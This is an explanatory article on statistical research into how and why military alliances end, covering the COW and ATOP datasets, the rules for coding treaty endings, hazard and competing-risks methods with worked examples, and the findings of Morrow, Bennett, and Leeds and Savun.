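# What ends military alliances: the quantitative evidence

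## How alliances and their endings are counted

A military alliance is a written agreement in which independent states promise one another military cooperation, neutrality or consultation in a conflict. Governments have signed hundreds of them since 1815, and historians often use them to date eras. Two opposed blocs of allies defined the Cold War, and many accounts of what followed begin with the collapse of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. For a long time political scientists paid far more attention to why states form alliances than to why they leave them. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied the second question statistically, using lists of treaties going back to the early nineteenth century to estimate which conditions, such as a shift in power or a change of regime, make an ending more likely.

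Those estimates depend on first deciding which agreements to count as alliances, and when and how each one ended. The second decision is much harder because every alliance begins with a signature and a date, but many disappear from the diplomatic record without anyone announcing that they are over.

### What counts as an alliance

Political scientists count states as allies only if they have signed a formal agreement. In ordinary speech the word covers any friendly country, so people call Israel an ally of the United States, although the two have no formal military treaty in force, as Williams notes in the textbook chapter *Alliances and War*. Signed texts are easier to code than informal friendships, but the restriction also has a theoretical basis. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) contrasts alliances with tacit alignments. Leaders enter an alliance, and often leave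 it, by a deliberate act, and they draft its obligations themselves. Signing also puts some of a leader's credibility at stake, both with foreign governments and with the public at home, whereas a tacit alignment can weaken without anyone breaking a commitment.

These texts contain several kinds of promise. In the classification Williams sets out, a defence promise commits a state to fight for a partner whose territory or sovereignty is attacked. An offence promise commits it to fight alongside the partner outside the allies' own territory even if nobody has attacked them; such pacts are historically rare. A neutrality promise allows a state to stay out of the partner's war but forbids it to help the partner's enemy. A nonaggression promise commits the parties only to refrain from fighting each other, and a consultation promise commits them only to talk in a military crisis, with a view to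 acting together.

Coders have to draw these lines finely. Under QoG's *Variable: Neutrality Obligation*, an entry in a University of Gothenburg data catalogue, a treaty does not count as a neutrality pact if a state promises only not to "take part in any coalition directed against the other party", because that wording is too general. The text must say that the state will remain neutral or that it will give the third state no aid of any kind. A single treaty may also contain several promises, bind one side more than the other, or apply only against certain adversaries, and some treaties are secret.

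Nonaggression pacts are the least clear case of an alliance. The two main lists of alliances include them, but Leeds and Savun exclude any treaty that promises only nonaggression. They argue that such a pact requires no coordination between its members, so how long it lasts depends on whatever keeps them at peace. That is a question about the causes of war, and an analysis that mixed these pacts with other alliances would explain neither the causes of war nor the end of alliances well.

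### The two lists, and what they leave out

The older list belongs to the Correlates of War project (COW), whose data on states, wars and capabilities underlie most statistical research on international conflict. J. David Singer and Melvin Small published the first version in 1966, covering 1815 to 1939, and extended it to 1965 in 1969. According to Correlates of War's *Formal Alliances (v4.1)*, the current version dates from April 2013 and covers 1816 to 2012. It classifies each alliance by its highest level of commitment, so a treaty that promises both defence and consultation counts as a defence pact. Defence pacts are Type I, neutrality pacts Type IIa, nonaggression pacts Type IIb, and agreements only to consult, which COW calls ententes, Type III. Since version 4, the files also list each member's obligations separately, which matters when one state has promised more than the other.

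Douglas Gibler, the political scientist at the University of Alabama who maintains the list, continues to revise it. Version 4.1 came out less than a month after version 4.0, which had left out two Israeli treaties. On his page *alliance data*, he also publishes the cases he considered and rejected, so that others can dispute individual decisions.

The newer list is the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset (ATOP). *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815-1944* (Leeds, Ritter and colleagues, 2002) introduced its first phase, which stopped at 1944. The QoG catalogue lists version 5.1, which covers 1815 to 2018 and was last updated in August 2022. ATOP codes each of the five promises as a separate yes or no, while COW ranks them and records the highest as the treaty's type, along with the treaty's members and dates. ATOP also codes many of the treaty's other terms, including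 how long it is to run, whether it needs ratification, whether it covers trade or other civilian matters, and how much military coordination it requires in peacetime.

ATOP records how alliances ended as well as when, and this is its important difference from COW for a study of endings. COW's dates alone don't show whether a treaty expired on schedule or one party repudiated it. The choice of dataset can also affect results on other questions. Leeds and colleagues reran an earlier study of alliance formation on the ATOP data to show how the change might affect existing conclusions.

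Both lists leave out most of the agreements that defence ministries now sign. Kinne (2020), in *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)*, counts only about a dozen new alliances since September 2001, most of which promise no more than consultation or nonaggression. Governments have turned instead to defence cooperation agreements. These are framework treaties, nearly always between two states, that cover routine work such as joint exercises, officer training, arms purchases and weapons research. His dataset contains nearly 2,000 of them from 1980 to 2010. All run for at least two years, and nearly half run for ten years or longer. The alliance lists exclude them because they contain no promises about what the signatories will do in a war. Officials sometimes stress this difference. When Indonesia signed such an agreement with China in 2007, its defence minister told the press, "We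 have no intention of signing a defense treaty with China."

For the same reason, the lists exclude strategic partnerships, in which two governments declare a broad intention to work together, unless the text includes one of the five promises. Kinne treats these partnerships as yet another kind of agreement, and does the same with treaties that regulate the status of foreign troops.

Because COW and ATOP omit defence cooperation agreements, their data do not show whether such agreements continue or replace military cooperation after an alliance ends. Mongolia signed nearly three dozen of them with other states after it lost its Soviet sponsor in the early 1990s, but anyone who looked only at alliances would think it had put little in its protector's place. Former allies may also end their promises about war but go on training together and selling each other weapons under such an agreement.

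### When an alliance is over

ATOP's coders begin with what governments say. According to Leeds and Savun, they count an alliance as ended if a leader announces that the government is abrogating it, declines to renew it when its term runs out, or declares it void because the other side has already broken it. If the members confirm that the alliance is still in force, the coders count it as continuing, whatever outsiders think of the members' conduct. For example, Kenya and Ethiopia had a mutual defence pact when Somalia and Ethiopia went to war in 1977. Kenya took no active part in the fighting, but the two governments reaffirmed the pact after the war, so ATOP counts it as unbroken.

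Many treaties produce no such statement, and for those that fall silent the coders apply default rules:

1. If the treaty has a fixed end date and needs active renewal to go on, they assume that it ended on that date.
2. If a member clearly violated a major provision, they assume that the alliance ended with the violation, unless there is evidence that the members chose to carry on regardless.
3. If the members broke off diplomatic relations, they assume that the alliance ended too.
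4. If the members signed a new agreement that contains everything in the old one, or that directly contradicts one of its major provisions, they assume that the new agreement replaced the old.

If none of these applies, the alliance counts as still in effect. Two states can therefore have several alliances at once, as long as no later treaty fully incorporates an earlier one.

These rules tend to count alliances as surviving. An open-ended treaty that both foreign ministries have forgotten still counts as in force until somebody contradicts it. This bias is probably unavoidable, because otherwise each coder would have to guess when a promise had lost its force. But some of the very long durations in the data may belong to alliances that nobody would have relied on.

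ATOP counts an alliance as ended by a change of government only if the new government says that it has ended. The Soviet government of 1917 declared all of Russia's alliances void, so ATOP counts them as ending then. The Russian government of 1991 promised to honour the Soviet Union's treaties, so ATOP counts those treaties as continuing. This rule matters because one of the main hypotheses in this literature is that a change of regime endangers alliances, which would have been true by definition if the coders had ended every treaty at every revolution.

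The coders then assign each ending to one of four types. Fulfilment means the alliance stopped at its scheduled date, whether because it had achieved its purpose or because a member had lost interest, waited out the term and declined to renew. Loss of independence means a member could no longer conduct its own foreign policy, for reasons that had nothing to do with the ally. Violation means a member broke a major provision or abandoned the treaty before its term ended. Renegotiation means the members agreed to change their main military obligations, for instance by replacing a promise to defend each other with a promise to consult. Leeds and Savun group violation and renegotiation as premature termination, because both follow from an active decision to change an existing commitment.

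When a state loses its independence, ATOP's coding of its alliances depends on whether an ally was responsible. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, ending Austria's alliance with Germany and its alliance with Hungary and Italy. ATOP codes the first as violated, because Germany destroyed its own partner, and the second as ended by loss of independence, because neither Hungary nor Italy had annexed Austria. Poland's alliance with Britain also ended through loss of independence, after Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Britain honoured the alliance by declaring war on Germany two days after the invasion began, but a study based only on how long alliances last would group it with the broken ones, as an alliance that failed within the year.

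The number of broken alliances depends on how a break is defined. Harrison (2013), in *Are Democracies More or Less Likely to Abrogate Alliances?*, counts an alliance as abrogated only if a member called on it and the other failed to do what the treaty required. His measure excludes treaties that a government renounced in peacetime, even if it did so because it expected to be called on. ATOP's measure includes these treaties but excludes cases in which an ally didn't join the fighting and its partner forgave it, as happened with Kenya.

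### How 304 alliances ended

The fullest published breakdown by type of ending covers 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Leeds and Savun took them from version 3.0 of ATOP and followed them to the end of 2001. They excluded treaties with three or more members, including NATO and the Warsaw Pact, because members may leave such treaties at different times. They also excluded alliances with any party that COW never recognised as a state, because they lacked data on it, and alliances formed after 1989, because hardly any of those had ended by 2001. The 304 cases represent 285 separate alliances. Sixteen treaties were substantially amended, some more than once, and each new version counts as a new case.

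| How the alliance ended | Number | Share of the 304 | Mean duration in days | In years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 105 | 34% | 3,227 | 8.8 |
| Renegotiation | 75 | 25% | 5,237 | 14.3 |
| Fulfilment | 47 | 16% | 2,900 | 7.9 |
| Loss of independence | 33 | 11% | 4,071 | 11.2 |
| Censored (no ending of these four kinds) | 44 | 15% | not given | not given |

Members ended 180 of the 304 alliances (59 per cent) prematurely. Only about a third ended in violation of the treaty, although this was the most common single way for an alliance to end. Earlier research had tended, wrongly, to treat every ending as a betrayal.

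The terms of the treaties have some influence on these proportions. About 70 per cent of the treaties specify how long they last, or conditions on which a member may leave. The rest are explicitly indefinite or do not mention duration. A treaty without an expiry date has fewer opportunities to end in fulfilment, and a government that wants to leave cannot wait for it to expire. Some of the violations in the table may reflect how the treaties were written as much as the character of the signatories.

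The durations need more caution than the counts because the reported means are inconsistent. Leeds and Savun give an overall mean of 3,389 days (9.3 years) for the alliances that ended, but weighting the four group means by the number of alliances in each gives about 3,855 days (10.6 years). Rounding cannot account for a gap of more than a year, so either the overall mean or at least one group mean is wrong, and the table does not show which. Fulfilled alliances have the shortest mean duration, but it is only 327 days below the mean for violated alliances, so an error in either could reverse their order. Leeds and Savun conclude that the length of an alliance is a poor guide to whether its members kept their word. Their reasoning is sound whatever the exact figures, because a wartime pact that does its job in two years is short and reliable.

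The paper is a June 2006 preprint, and a revised version appeared in 2007 as *Terminating Alliances*, whose abstract describes the same sample of bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. The count of violations has some outside support, since Harrison cites the published article for the finding that opportunistic abrogation accounts for about a third of endings. The durations do not have this support. Until someone recomputes them from the replication data, neither overall mean is a reliable measure of how long an alliance typically lasts.

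Both averages would in any case be too low, because they leave out the 44 censored cases. Seventeen of these are alliances whose members replaced the treaty with a new one containing the same main obligations, so the commitment continued. The other 27 were still in force when the study closed on 31 December 2001. As none of the treaties dates from later than 1989, each of the 27 had by then lasted at least twelve years, already longer than either average. Leaving them out therefore removes some of the most durable alliances in the sample because they were durable. Even if all 27 had ended on the day the study closed, after only twelve years each, including them would raise the weighted mean from 3,855 days to about 3,905. The true figure must be higher, but nobody can say by how much without knowing when the surviving alliances will end.

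### Hazard, censoring and competing risks

Duration analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study patient survival, deals with this problem by estimating how likely an alliance is to end in a given year if it has lasted until then. Alliances still in force can contribute to this estimate even though their final duration is unknown. Five invented alliances, all begun in the same year, illustrate the method. A member violates alliance A after two years. The members of B renegotiate it after four, C is fulfilled after six, and a member of D violates it after eight. E is still in force after ten years, when the data stop.

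The four alliances that ended lasted five years on average. Including the ten years E has completed raises the average to six, which is still too low because E has not ended. The alternative is to count exposure, the total time the alliances were in force. For these five it is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 years, which researchers call 30 alliance-years. Four of the alliances ended in that time, a rate of about 13 per cent a year, known as the hazard. If the hazard were constant, the expected life of an alliance would be 30 divided by 4, or seven and a half years, which is 50 per cent longer than the five-year average.

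The hazard can change from year to year. In year two, one of the five alliances in force ended, so the hazard for that year was one in five. It was one in four in year four, one in three in year six, and one in two in year eight. In the years between, it was zero. With real data the sequence is smoother, and it shows whether alliances become more or less fragile as they age.

E is a censored case, so its ten years count in full towards the exposure but it contributes no ending. Censoring differs from deletion, which would remove the years as well. The difference matters most when a researcher is studying only one way of ending, such as violation. A and D were violated, while B and C ended in other ways and can no longer be violated. But B went four years without a violation and C went six, and those years are evidence about how often violations happen. A researcher who keeps them, and treats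 B and C as censored from the moment they ended, counts two violations in 30 alliance-years, a hazard of just under 7 per cent. Dropping B and C would leave two violations in 20 alliance-years and raise the hazard to 10 per cent.

A competing risks analysis repeats this calculation for each way an alliance can end. Each model treats alliances that ended in any other way as censored, so a renegotiated alliance is censored in the model of violation. In this example, the hazards are two in 30 for violation, one in 30 for renegotiation and one in 30 for fulfilment, which add up to the overall four in 30. Separate models let researchers see whether a condition raises one hazard while leaving the others unchanged or even lowering them, whereas a single model of duration would combine these effects.

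Papers usually report the effect of a condition as a hazard ratio, the factor by which the condition multiplies the hazard. Suppose that soon after signing, one member of A and one member of D gained or lost a great deal of power, and that no member of B, C or E did. If only premature terminations count as endings, C's fulfilment is censored. A and D had two such endings in 10 alliance-years, a hazard of 20 per cent. B, C and E had one in 20 alliance-years, a hazard of 5 per cent. The hazard ratio is 4, which a paper might also report as an increase of 300 per cent.

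Leeds and Savun obtain their ratios from the Cox proportional hazards model. The model assumes that the condition multiplies the underlying hazard by the same factor throughout an alliance's life, but assumes nothing about how that hazard changes with the alliance's age. At each ending, it compares the alliance that ended with all those that could have. If h is the unknown ratio, A and D each have a weight of h and the other alliances a weight of 1. In year two, all five are in force, so the chance that A is the one to end is h/(2h + 3). In year four, B, C, D and E remain, and the chance that it is B is 1/(h + 3). In year eight, only D and E remain, and the chance that it is D is h/(h + 1). The estimate is the value of h that maximizes the product of these three fractions, which is about 3.4. It differs from 4 because the Cox model uses only the order in which the alliances ended, not the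 number of years between endings. Neither figure means much with so few cases. If h were 1, meaning that power shifts have no effect, the product would still be 60 per cent as large as its maximum.

A hazard ratio also does not measure how common endings are. The preprint's models use 3,878 alliance-years from 289 of the 304 alliances. Dividing the 180 premature terminations by those alliance-years gives a rate of a little under 5 per cent a year, which is rough because some of the 180 may come from the 15 alliances without full data. A condition that doubled the hazard would raise the rate to about 9 per cent a year. Alliances can therefore last for decades even under conditions with the large hazard ratios found in this literature.

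One weakness of competing risks analysis is how it treats cases such as B. Censoring B in year four assumes that, if its members had not renegotiated, it would have faced the same risk of violation as comparable alliances still in force. Leeds and Savun explicitly assume that the different risks are independent once the model accounts for the conditions it measures. Yet they also suggest that a partner may agree to new terms because the other side could credibly threaten to leave. When that happens, renegotiation removes the alliances closest to being broken from the sample, and the hazard of violation estimated from the rest is too low. The preprint's data cannot show how often this happens, because a successful threat produces an agreed amendment and no violation to code.

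## The first studies of how long alliances last

The two studies that shaped this debate were published in 1991 and 1997, several years before ATOP. Researchers did not yet have ATOP's record of how alliances ended, so they looked for conditions that distinguish long alliances from short ones and treated all endings alike.

In balance of power theory, several major powers have roughly equal strength, and states ally to offset whichever rival is growing too strong. Allies matter only for the military capability they add, so the alliance has no further use once the threat has passed. Political scientists call this the capability-aggregation model. In power transition theory, a single dominant state gathers lesser powers that share its ideology into a large and lasting alliance. Morrow (1991), in *Alliances and Asymmetry*, argued that each theory was right only about the alliances it considered,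 and that how long an alliance lasts depends on what its members exchange.

### Security in exchange for autonomy

Morrow distinguishes two benefits a state can get from an alliance. Security is the state's ability to preserve the existing settlement of the issues it cares about, and autonomy is its freedom to pursue changes it wants. Miyaoka explains in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* that security comes mainly from an ally's military strength, while autonomy can come from bases on the ally's soil or from control over its foreign and domestic policies. In a symmetric alliance, both members gain the same kind of benefit. In an asymmetric one, "one ally gains security and the other autonomy". Asymmetric alliances are usually between a major power and a minor power, because a weak state has little military strength to offer a strong one and makes concessions in return for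 protection.

The security treaty that Japan and the United States signed in 1960 comes close to such an exchange. Article 5 commits both states to act against an armed attack on territory under Japanese administration, and Article 6 allows American forces to use bases in Japan.

An example with invented numbers shows why a change in power should strain an alliance of this kind. Suppose that a minor power provides bases to a major power in return for protection. The protection is worth 5 units to the minor power, which gives up autonomy worth 3. The bases are worth 4 units to the major power, which uses 2 units of resources to provide the protection. Each side gains 2 units overall. If the major power then loses half its strength, its protection is worth only 2.5 to the minor power, which is still giving up 3. The minor power would now do better to leave, unless it can get easier terms. If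 the major power gives up a third of the bases, the minor power gives up only 2 units of autonomy for protection worth 2.5, and the major power gets bases worth about 2.7 for protection that uses 2 units of resources. Both are then better off staying.

According to Miyaoka, Morrow expected a state whose capabilities are growing to demand more autonomy from its ally, and the ally of a declining state to demand more from that state. Morrow therefore predicted that alliances are more likely to end when their members' power changes, whether it rises or falls.

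A change in the minor power's strength should matter much less. If it loses half its army, its bases are still worth 4 to the major power, and it still relies on the major power for protection. Suppose instead that two equal allies each give up 3 to receive military support worth 5. If either loses half its strength, its support is worth only 2.5, less than the 3 its partner gives up. Asymmetric alliances should therefore last longer than symmetric ones, because they depend on the power of one member rather than both.

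To estimate the size of this advantage, suppose that in any five-year period each state has an independent 20 per cent chance of a shift in power large enough to end an alliance that depends on it. An asymmetric alliance then has a 20 per cent chance of ending in each period and an expected life of 25 years. A symmetric alliance has a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) and an expected life of about 14 years. If each state's chance is p, symmetric alliances end at 2 − p times the rate of asymmetric ones. This mechanism can therefore at most double the rate, and any larger difference would need another explanation.

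### What Morrow found

Morrow tested his argument on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. States formed 26 symmetric and 16 asymmetric alliances in the nineteenth century, and 62 and 60 in the twentieth, so the asymmetric share rose from 38 to 49 per cent. The lower share in the nineteenth century fits the common view of that period as the age of the balance of power. Asymmetric alliances lasted longer on average than symmetric ones in both centuries. Comparing them within each century matters because twentieth-century alliances might have lasted longer for some unrelated reason, in which case pooling the two centuries would have overstated the effect of asymmetry.

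He also found support for his prediction about changes in power. According to Leeds and Savun, he found that the more members' power changed in a five-year period, the more likely their alliance was to end in that period.

Both findings follow from Morrow's theory, but they are only indirect evidence that strong and weak states trade security for autonomy. Morrow defines asymmetry by the benefits each side receives. Those are hard to observe, so he sorted states by rank, as minor powers, major powers or superpowers. Leeds and Savun describe the exchange in Morrow's argument as implicit, since it need not appear in the treaty. A long-lived alliance between a strong and a weak state could reflect such a bargain or something else that ties strong states to weak ones.

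Trade is one such tie. *Trade and asymmetric alliances* starts from the idea that a major power offers protection where it has commerce to protect. It finds that trade makes an alliance between a major and a minor power more likely to form and less likely to dissolve. It finds no evidence that forming an alliance increases trade between the members, which counts against the explanation that allies trade more because they are allies. If commerce holds these alliances together, they could outlast alliances between equals even if the minor power conceded no autonomy.

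Japan's later history raises a different difficulty for Morrow's reasoning, which implies that a state growing stronger should ask for some of its autonomy back. Japan's military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s, and it has widened its cooperation with the United States. The two governments' 1978 guidelines dealt with an attack on Japan, the 1997 guidelines added crises in the surrounding area, and the 2015 guidelines added attacks on other countries. Yet the area of the American bases changed little between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and over much of that time Japan took on more of the cost of keeping the troops there. Miyaoka suggests that the bases also serve Japan, because an attack on the country would draw American forces in automatically. If so, a base partly provides security to its host, and security and autonomy are harder to separate than the theory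 requires.

The case fits Morrow's account of the bargain poorly, but it fits his forecast of how long the alliance would last much better. He expected an asymmetric alliance to survive changes in the weaker member's strength, and this one has lasted for decades. A single alliance is not enough to confirm or refute his theory, but it shows that a prediction about duration may be correct even when the reasoning behind it is partly wrong.

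### Four models in one test

By the mid-1990s political scientists had proposed several explanations of alliance duration and had tested them separately. Bennett (1997), in *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration, 1816-1984*, objected that separate tests leave out too much. Suppose, for example, that alliances between democracies end at a rate of 4 per cent a year and all others at 8 per cent, and that asymmetry makes no difference. If three-quarters of asymmetric alliances but only a quarter of symmetric ones are between democracies, the asymmetric group will end at 5 per cent a year and the symmetric group at 7 per cent. A researcher who measured only asymmetry would conclude that symmetric alliances are 40 per cent more likely to end, and would need to measure democracy as well to see that it explains the whole difference.

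Bennett therefore tested four models together on 207 alliances. He used a hazard model in which conditions can change during an alliance's life. If a member became a democracy twelve years after signing, for instance, the model would classify the alliance differently from then on. According to Leeds and Savun, he used five-year periods, as Morrow had. He asked whether a change in members' power or regime, or the end of a war, made an alliance more likely to end in the same period.

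| Model | What should keep an alliance together or end it | Bennett's result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability aggregation | It lasts while members face a threat that they need each other's strength to meet | One hypothesis received some support; another variable had a significant effect in the wrong direction |
| Security for autonomy | It lasts longer if a large state allies with a small one; changes in members' power endanger it | Key elements had the expected effect |
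| Domestic politics | It lasts longer between liberal democracies; a change of regime endangers it | Key elements had the expected effect |
| Institutionalization | It becomes more secure with time, as members build joint institutions | Alliances became more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted |

The second row seems to conflict with later accounts of the article. Leeds and Savun write that Bennett's analysis did not support Morrow's finding that asymmetric alliances last longer, whereas Bennett counts key elements of Morrow's model among the successes in his abstract. Both statements can be true, because the model makes two predictions. Most likely, changes in members' power had the expected effect and asymmetry did not. Bennett's results on domestic politics appear similarly mixed. Leeds and Savun cite him among those who found that alliances involving democracies last longer, but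 they add that he found no statistically significant effect of a change in regime.

Morrow's claim about changing power seems to have held up in Bennett's test, which allowed for rival explanations, but the claim about asymmetry seems not to have. Bennett's sample was larger than Morrow's and ended almost twenty years later, so the difference in results may come partly from the cases and partly from the added variables.

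The result for capability aggregation is harder to interpret. Bennett took it as a sign of possible problems with the model, but his abstract does not name the variable involved. Leeds and Savun report that he tested a hypothesis about changes in the power of allies compared with that of their enemies and found "no support" for it. That could mean either that the variable had no significant effect or that it had a significant effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted, which would be evidence against the model rather than just a lack of support.

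On the capability-aggregation view, allies who gain on their enemies need one another less, so their alliance should be in more danger. If this was the variable whose effect was reversed, alliances were more likely to break up when their members were losing ground, perhaps because states abandon partners who can no longer help them. But that identification is only a guess, so we can't say Bennett showed that alliances dissolve when the balance turns against them.

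### Whether alliances weaken with age

After controlling for the other conditions in his model, Bennett found that older alliances were more likely to dissolve than younger ones. The institutionalization model gives a plausible reason to expect the opposite. Allies who have set up joint commands, built bases and learned to plan together would have to repeat those investments with a new partner. The investments build up over the years, so each further year should make a break less likely.

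Estimates of this kind are hard to trust, because the alliances that reach old age are not a random sample of those that states signed. In *Modeling Duration Dependence*, Zorn (2000) distinguishes a true effect of age, in which lasting longer changes an alliance's prospects, from a spurious one caused by unmeasured differences between alliances. The problem can be illustrated with 200 invented alliances whose chances of ending don't change as they age. Half are fragile, with a 50 per cent chance of ending in every five-year period, and half are sturdy, with a 10 per cent chance.

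| Five-year period | Fragile alliances in force at the start | Sturdy alliances in force at the start | Endings in the period | Observed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 30% |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 34 | 24% |
| 3 | 25 | 81 | about 21 | 19% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 72.9 | about 14 | 16% |

The observed hazard would fall by almost half because the fragile alliances drop out, leaving mostly alliances that were sturdy from the start. It would keep falling towards 10 per cent in later periods. A researcher who could not tell the two kinds apart might wrongly conclude that alliances grow stronger with time.

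The bias always runs in this direction. At any moment, the slope of the observed hazard equals the average slope of the surviving alliances' own hazards minus the variance of those hazards. A variance cannot be negative, so unmeasured differences can only make the observed hazard fall faster or rise more slowly than the individual hazards do on average. The observed hazard can even fall while every alliance is becoming more fragile. If both rates in the example grew by a tenth each period, the observed hazard would still fall from 30 per cent to about 27 per cent and then to about 23 per cent.

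Bennett estimated that alliances become more likely to end as they age, a pattern that a mixture of sturdy and fragile alliances cannot have produced. If his model did not account for such differences, the risk probably rose more steeply than he estimated. His result is therefore more robust than the opposite finding would have been.

Bennett's result is still weak evidence about institutions. It relies on an alliance's age as a proxy for how far its members had built it up, which doesn't distinguish a treaty left unused for thirty years from one of the same age with a permanent staff. Older alliances could be more fragile on average even if joint institutions protect the alliances that have them. This proxy was hard to avoid before ATOP coded peacetime military coordination.

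Age may also have different effects on different alliances. In the Weibull model, a standard tool of duration analysis, the hazard is proportional to the alliance's age raised to the power p − 1. The hazard rises with age if p is above 1, falls if p is below 1, and stays constant if p is 1. If p is 1.5, for example, a twenty-year-old alliance faces twice the hazard of a five-year-old one. The ordinary model estimates a single p for the whole sample. Zorn extended it so that measured conditions can affect both p and the overall level of the hazard, and used data on alliances as an illustration. His model could detect, for instance, that the hazard rises with age for alliances between equals but falls for those between strong and weak states, a difference that a single p would hide.

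### One kind of ending, and change without a baseline

Both studies treated all types of alliance ending alike. Leeds and Savun object that the theories are about decisions, while many of these alliances ended without anyone deciding to abandon them.

This treatment is a particular problem for Morrow's theory. In the example of the declining major power, the two allies could part or agree on fewer bases. The theory explains why the old bargain no longer suits both sides, but does not by itself determine which of these will happen. If the members replace their treaty with a weaker one, a duration study may record an ending even though they are still cooperating on new terms. A finding that changes in power end alliances could therefore mean that such changes cause betrayals, renegotiations, or both.

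Expiry dates also affect estimates of how an alliance's risk of ending, or hazard, changes with age. A ten-year treaty cannot expire in its third year, so its hazard may stay low for a decade and then jump when the term runs out, even if the alliance has not weakened. Across a sample, the effect depends on the mix of treaty lengths, since short treaties produce a cluster of early endings and long ones a cluster of late endings.

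Leeds and Savun also object to how the two studies measured change. Governments sign an alliance because it suits conditions at the time, so the natural comparison is between those conditions and present ones. Morrow and Bennett instead measured how much had changed within each five-year period. If a member's power grows by 5 per cent in every period, it is 34 per cent stronger after thirty years than when it signed, but the studies would record six small changes and no large one. If a member loses 30 per cent of its power in one period and recovers it in the next, they would record two large changes, although the balance between the allies is back where it began after ten years.

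One reason to measure change within a period is that allies may be able to adjust to a slow drift but not to a shock, in which case the speed of a change would matter more than its total. But a five-year period can hide the order of events. If an alliance ended in 1911 and a former member rearmed in 1913, both events might fall in the same period, and the rearmament could look like a cause of the ending when it was a consequence.

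The missing baseline may help explain why Bennett's alliances became more fragile with age. The longer an alliance lasts, the more time its members' power, governments and enemies have had to change since the signing. If the total change is what ends alliances, but a model measures only the latest five years of it, the alliance's age will act as a proxy for the earlier change and will appear to be a cause itself. When Leeds and Savun wrote in 2006, they knew of no study with a large number of cases that had measured change since the signing.

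## Separating broken alliances from renegotiated ones

Leeds and Savun compared the members' situation in each year of an alliance with their situation in the year they signed it. They also used ATOP's record of how alliances ended to estimate the risk of violation separately from the risk of renegotiation.

### When an alliance stops paying

Their argument starts from the burdens of having an ally. A government cannot recover the effort of negotiating a treaty by leaving it, so that effort should not affect a later decision to stay. For as long as the alliance lasts, members have to run joint organisations, plan together and give up some freedom in foreign policy. If somebody attacks the partner, a leader must either enter a war or abandon an ally in need. In return, the alliance deters enemies and lets its members specialise in different parts of their common defence.

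Leeds and Savun assume that the benefits exceeded these costs when the alliance was signed, so a government will want to leave only if something has changed since. Every alliance in the data looked worth having when its members signed it, yet earlier studies had mostly tried to predict how long an alliance would last from its initial value. Initial value probably still matters somewhat, since an alliance whose benefits far exceeded its costs at the start can survive a larger change.

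An alliance can lose value when a member becomes either weaker or stronger. A weaker state adds less to deterrence and can safely promise less. A stronger one can rely more on its own forces and may come to prefer freedom of action to a partner's help. A change of regime alters what leaders must do to stay in office, which may lead them to adopt foreign policies the ally finds hard to accommodate. A new alliance with an outside state can make the old one unnecessary or conflict with it. Allies may also lose interest once the threat that brought them together recedes.

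A government that wants to leave an alliance may still stay, because breaking a treaty damages its reputation. Suppose it expects to lose 2 units by staying in an outdated alliance until the treaty expires. If breaking the treaty would do 3 units of damage to its reputation, it will stay, although it would not sign the same treaty today. If it can get the partner to accept new terms, and negotiating them takes only 1 unit of effort, it will renegotiate.

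Leeds and Savun therefore expected some conditions to affect mainly how an alliance ends. Democracy, a difference in rank between members, promises on non-military matters and joint military institutions should make violation less likely, because each gives a government more to lose by breaking its word. A fixed term should make renegotiation more likely, since it gives members regular occasions to revise the treaty. Formal ratification should discourage both violation and renegotiation.

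### Measuring change since the signing

The study uses the same ten conditions in three Cox models, one each for premature termination, violation and renegotiation. Leeds and Savun updated all time-varying conditions annually, whereas Morrow and Bennett had used five-year periods.

They analysed each alliance as a whole, without trying to decide which member ended it. Responsibility is hard to establish because former allies have reason to blame each other. The drawback is that a result about democracies, for example, applies to alliances that contain democracies and doesn't show whether the democracies or their partners broke the agreement.

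The study measures power as each state's share of world capabilities, using the COW index known as CINC. An alliance counts as changed in any year when at least one member's share is more than 10 per cent above or below its level at the signing. For a state that signed with a 2 per cent share, that means falling below 1.8 per cent or rising above 2.2 per cent. Because the baseline is fixed, a share that grows by 5 per cent every five years counts as a change after ten years. If a member loses power and then regains it, the alliance counts as changed only until that member's share is back within 10 per cent of its original level.

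The regime measure comes from Polity IV, a dataset that scores states every year on separate 11-point scales of democracy and autocracy. A move of at least two points by either member since the signing counts as a regime change, but a new leader taking office under the same rules does not.

The cut-offs for power and regime are arbitrary, but Leeds and Savun found the same results with thresholds anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent for power and one or three points for regime.

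The variable for new outside alliances equals 1 only in years when a member signs an alliance with an outside state, and 0 otherwise. But a change in a member's power or regime stays in the data for as long as that member differs from what it was when the original alliance was signed.

### What raised the risk of an early ending

A Cox model gives a coefficient for each condition, and raising e (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient gives the hazard ratio. In the premature termination model, the coefficient for a change in power is 0.632, so the hazard ratio is 1.88, an 88 per cent increase in the hazard. Leeds and Savun report the percentages that test their hypotheses, and the other figures below follow from their coefficients in the same way. Brackets mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning chance could plausibly have produced them.

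| Condition | Premature termination | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's power has changed by over 10% since signing | +88% | +154% | (+30%) |
| A member's regime has changed since signing | +53% | +76% | (+15%) |
| A member forms a new outside alliance that year | +226% | +119% | +520% |
| Each democratic member | −44% | −55% | (−12%) |
| One major and one minor power | −54% | −59% | −46% |
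| Treaty also covers non-military cooperation | −32% | −62% | (+50%) |
| Treaty required ratification | (−33%) | (−20%) | (−60%) |
| Treaty specifies its duration | (+36%) | (−3%) | +168% |
| Each step up in peacetime military coordination | +72% | +102% | (+20%) |

The tenth condition, a fall in external threat, raised the hazard of premature termination by 62 per cent, though the significance of that estimate depends on how large a fall must be to count.

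The average rate of premature endings calculated earlier is about 4.6 per cent a year. At that rate, an alliance has about a 62 per cent chance of going ten years without a premature ending (0.954 to the tenth power), provided nothing else ends it first. If a lasting change in power raises the hazard by 88 per cent, the rate becomes about 8.7 per cent a year and the ten-year chance falls to about 40 per cent. That would mean about 22 more premature endings per 100 alliances over a decade.

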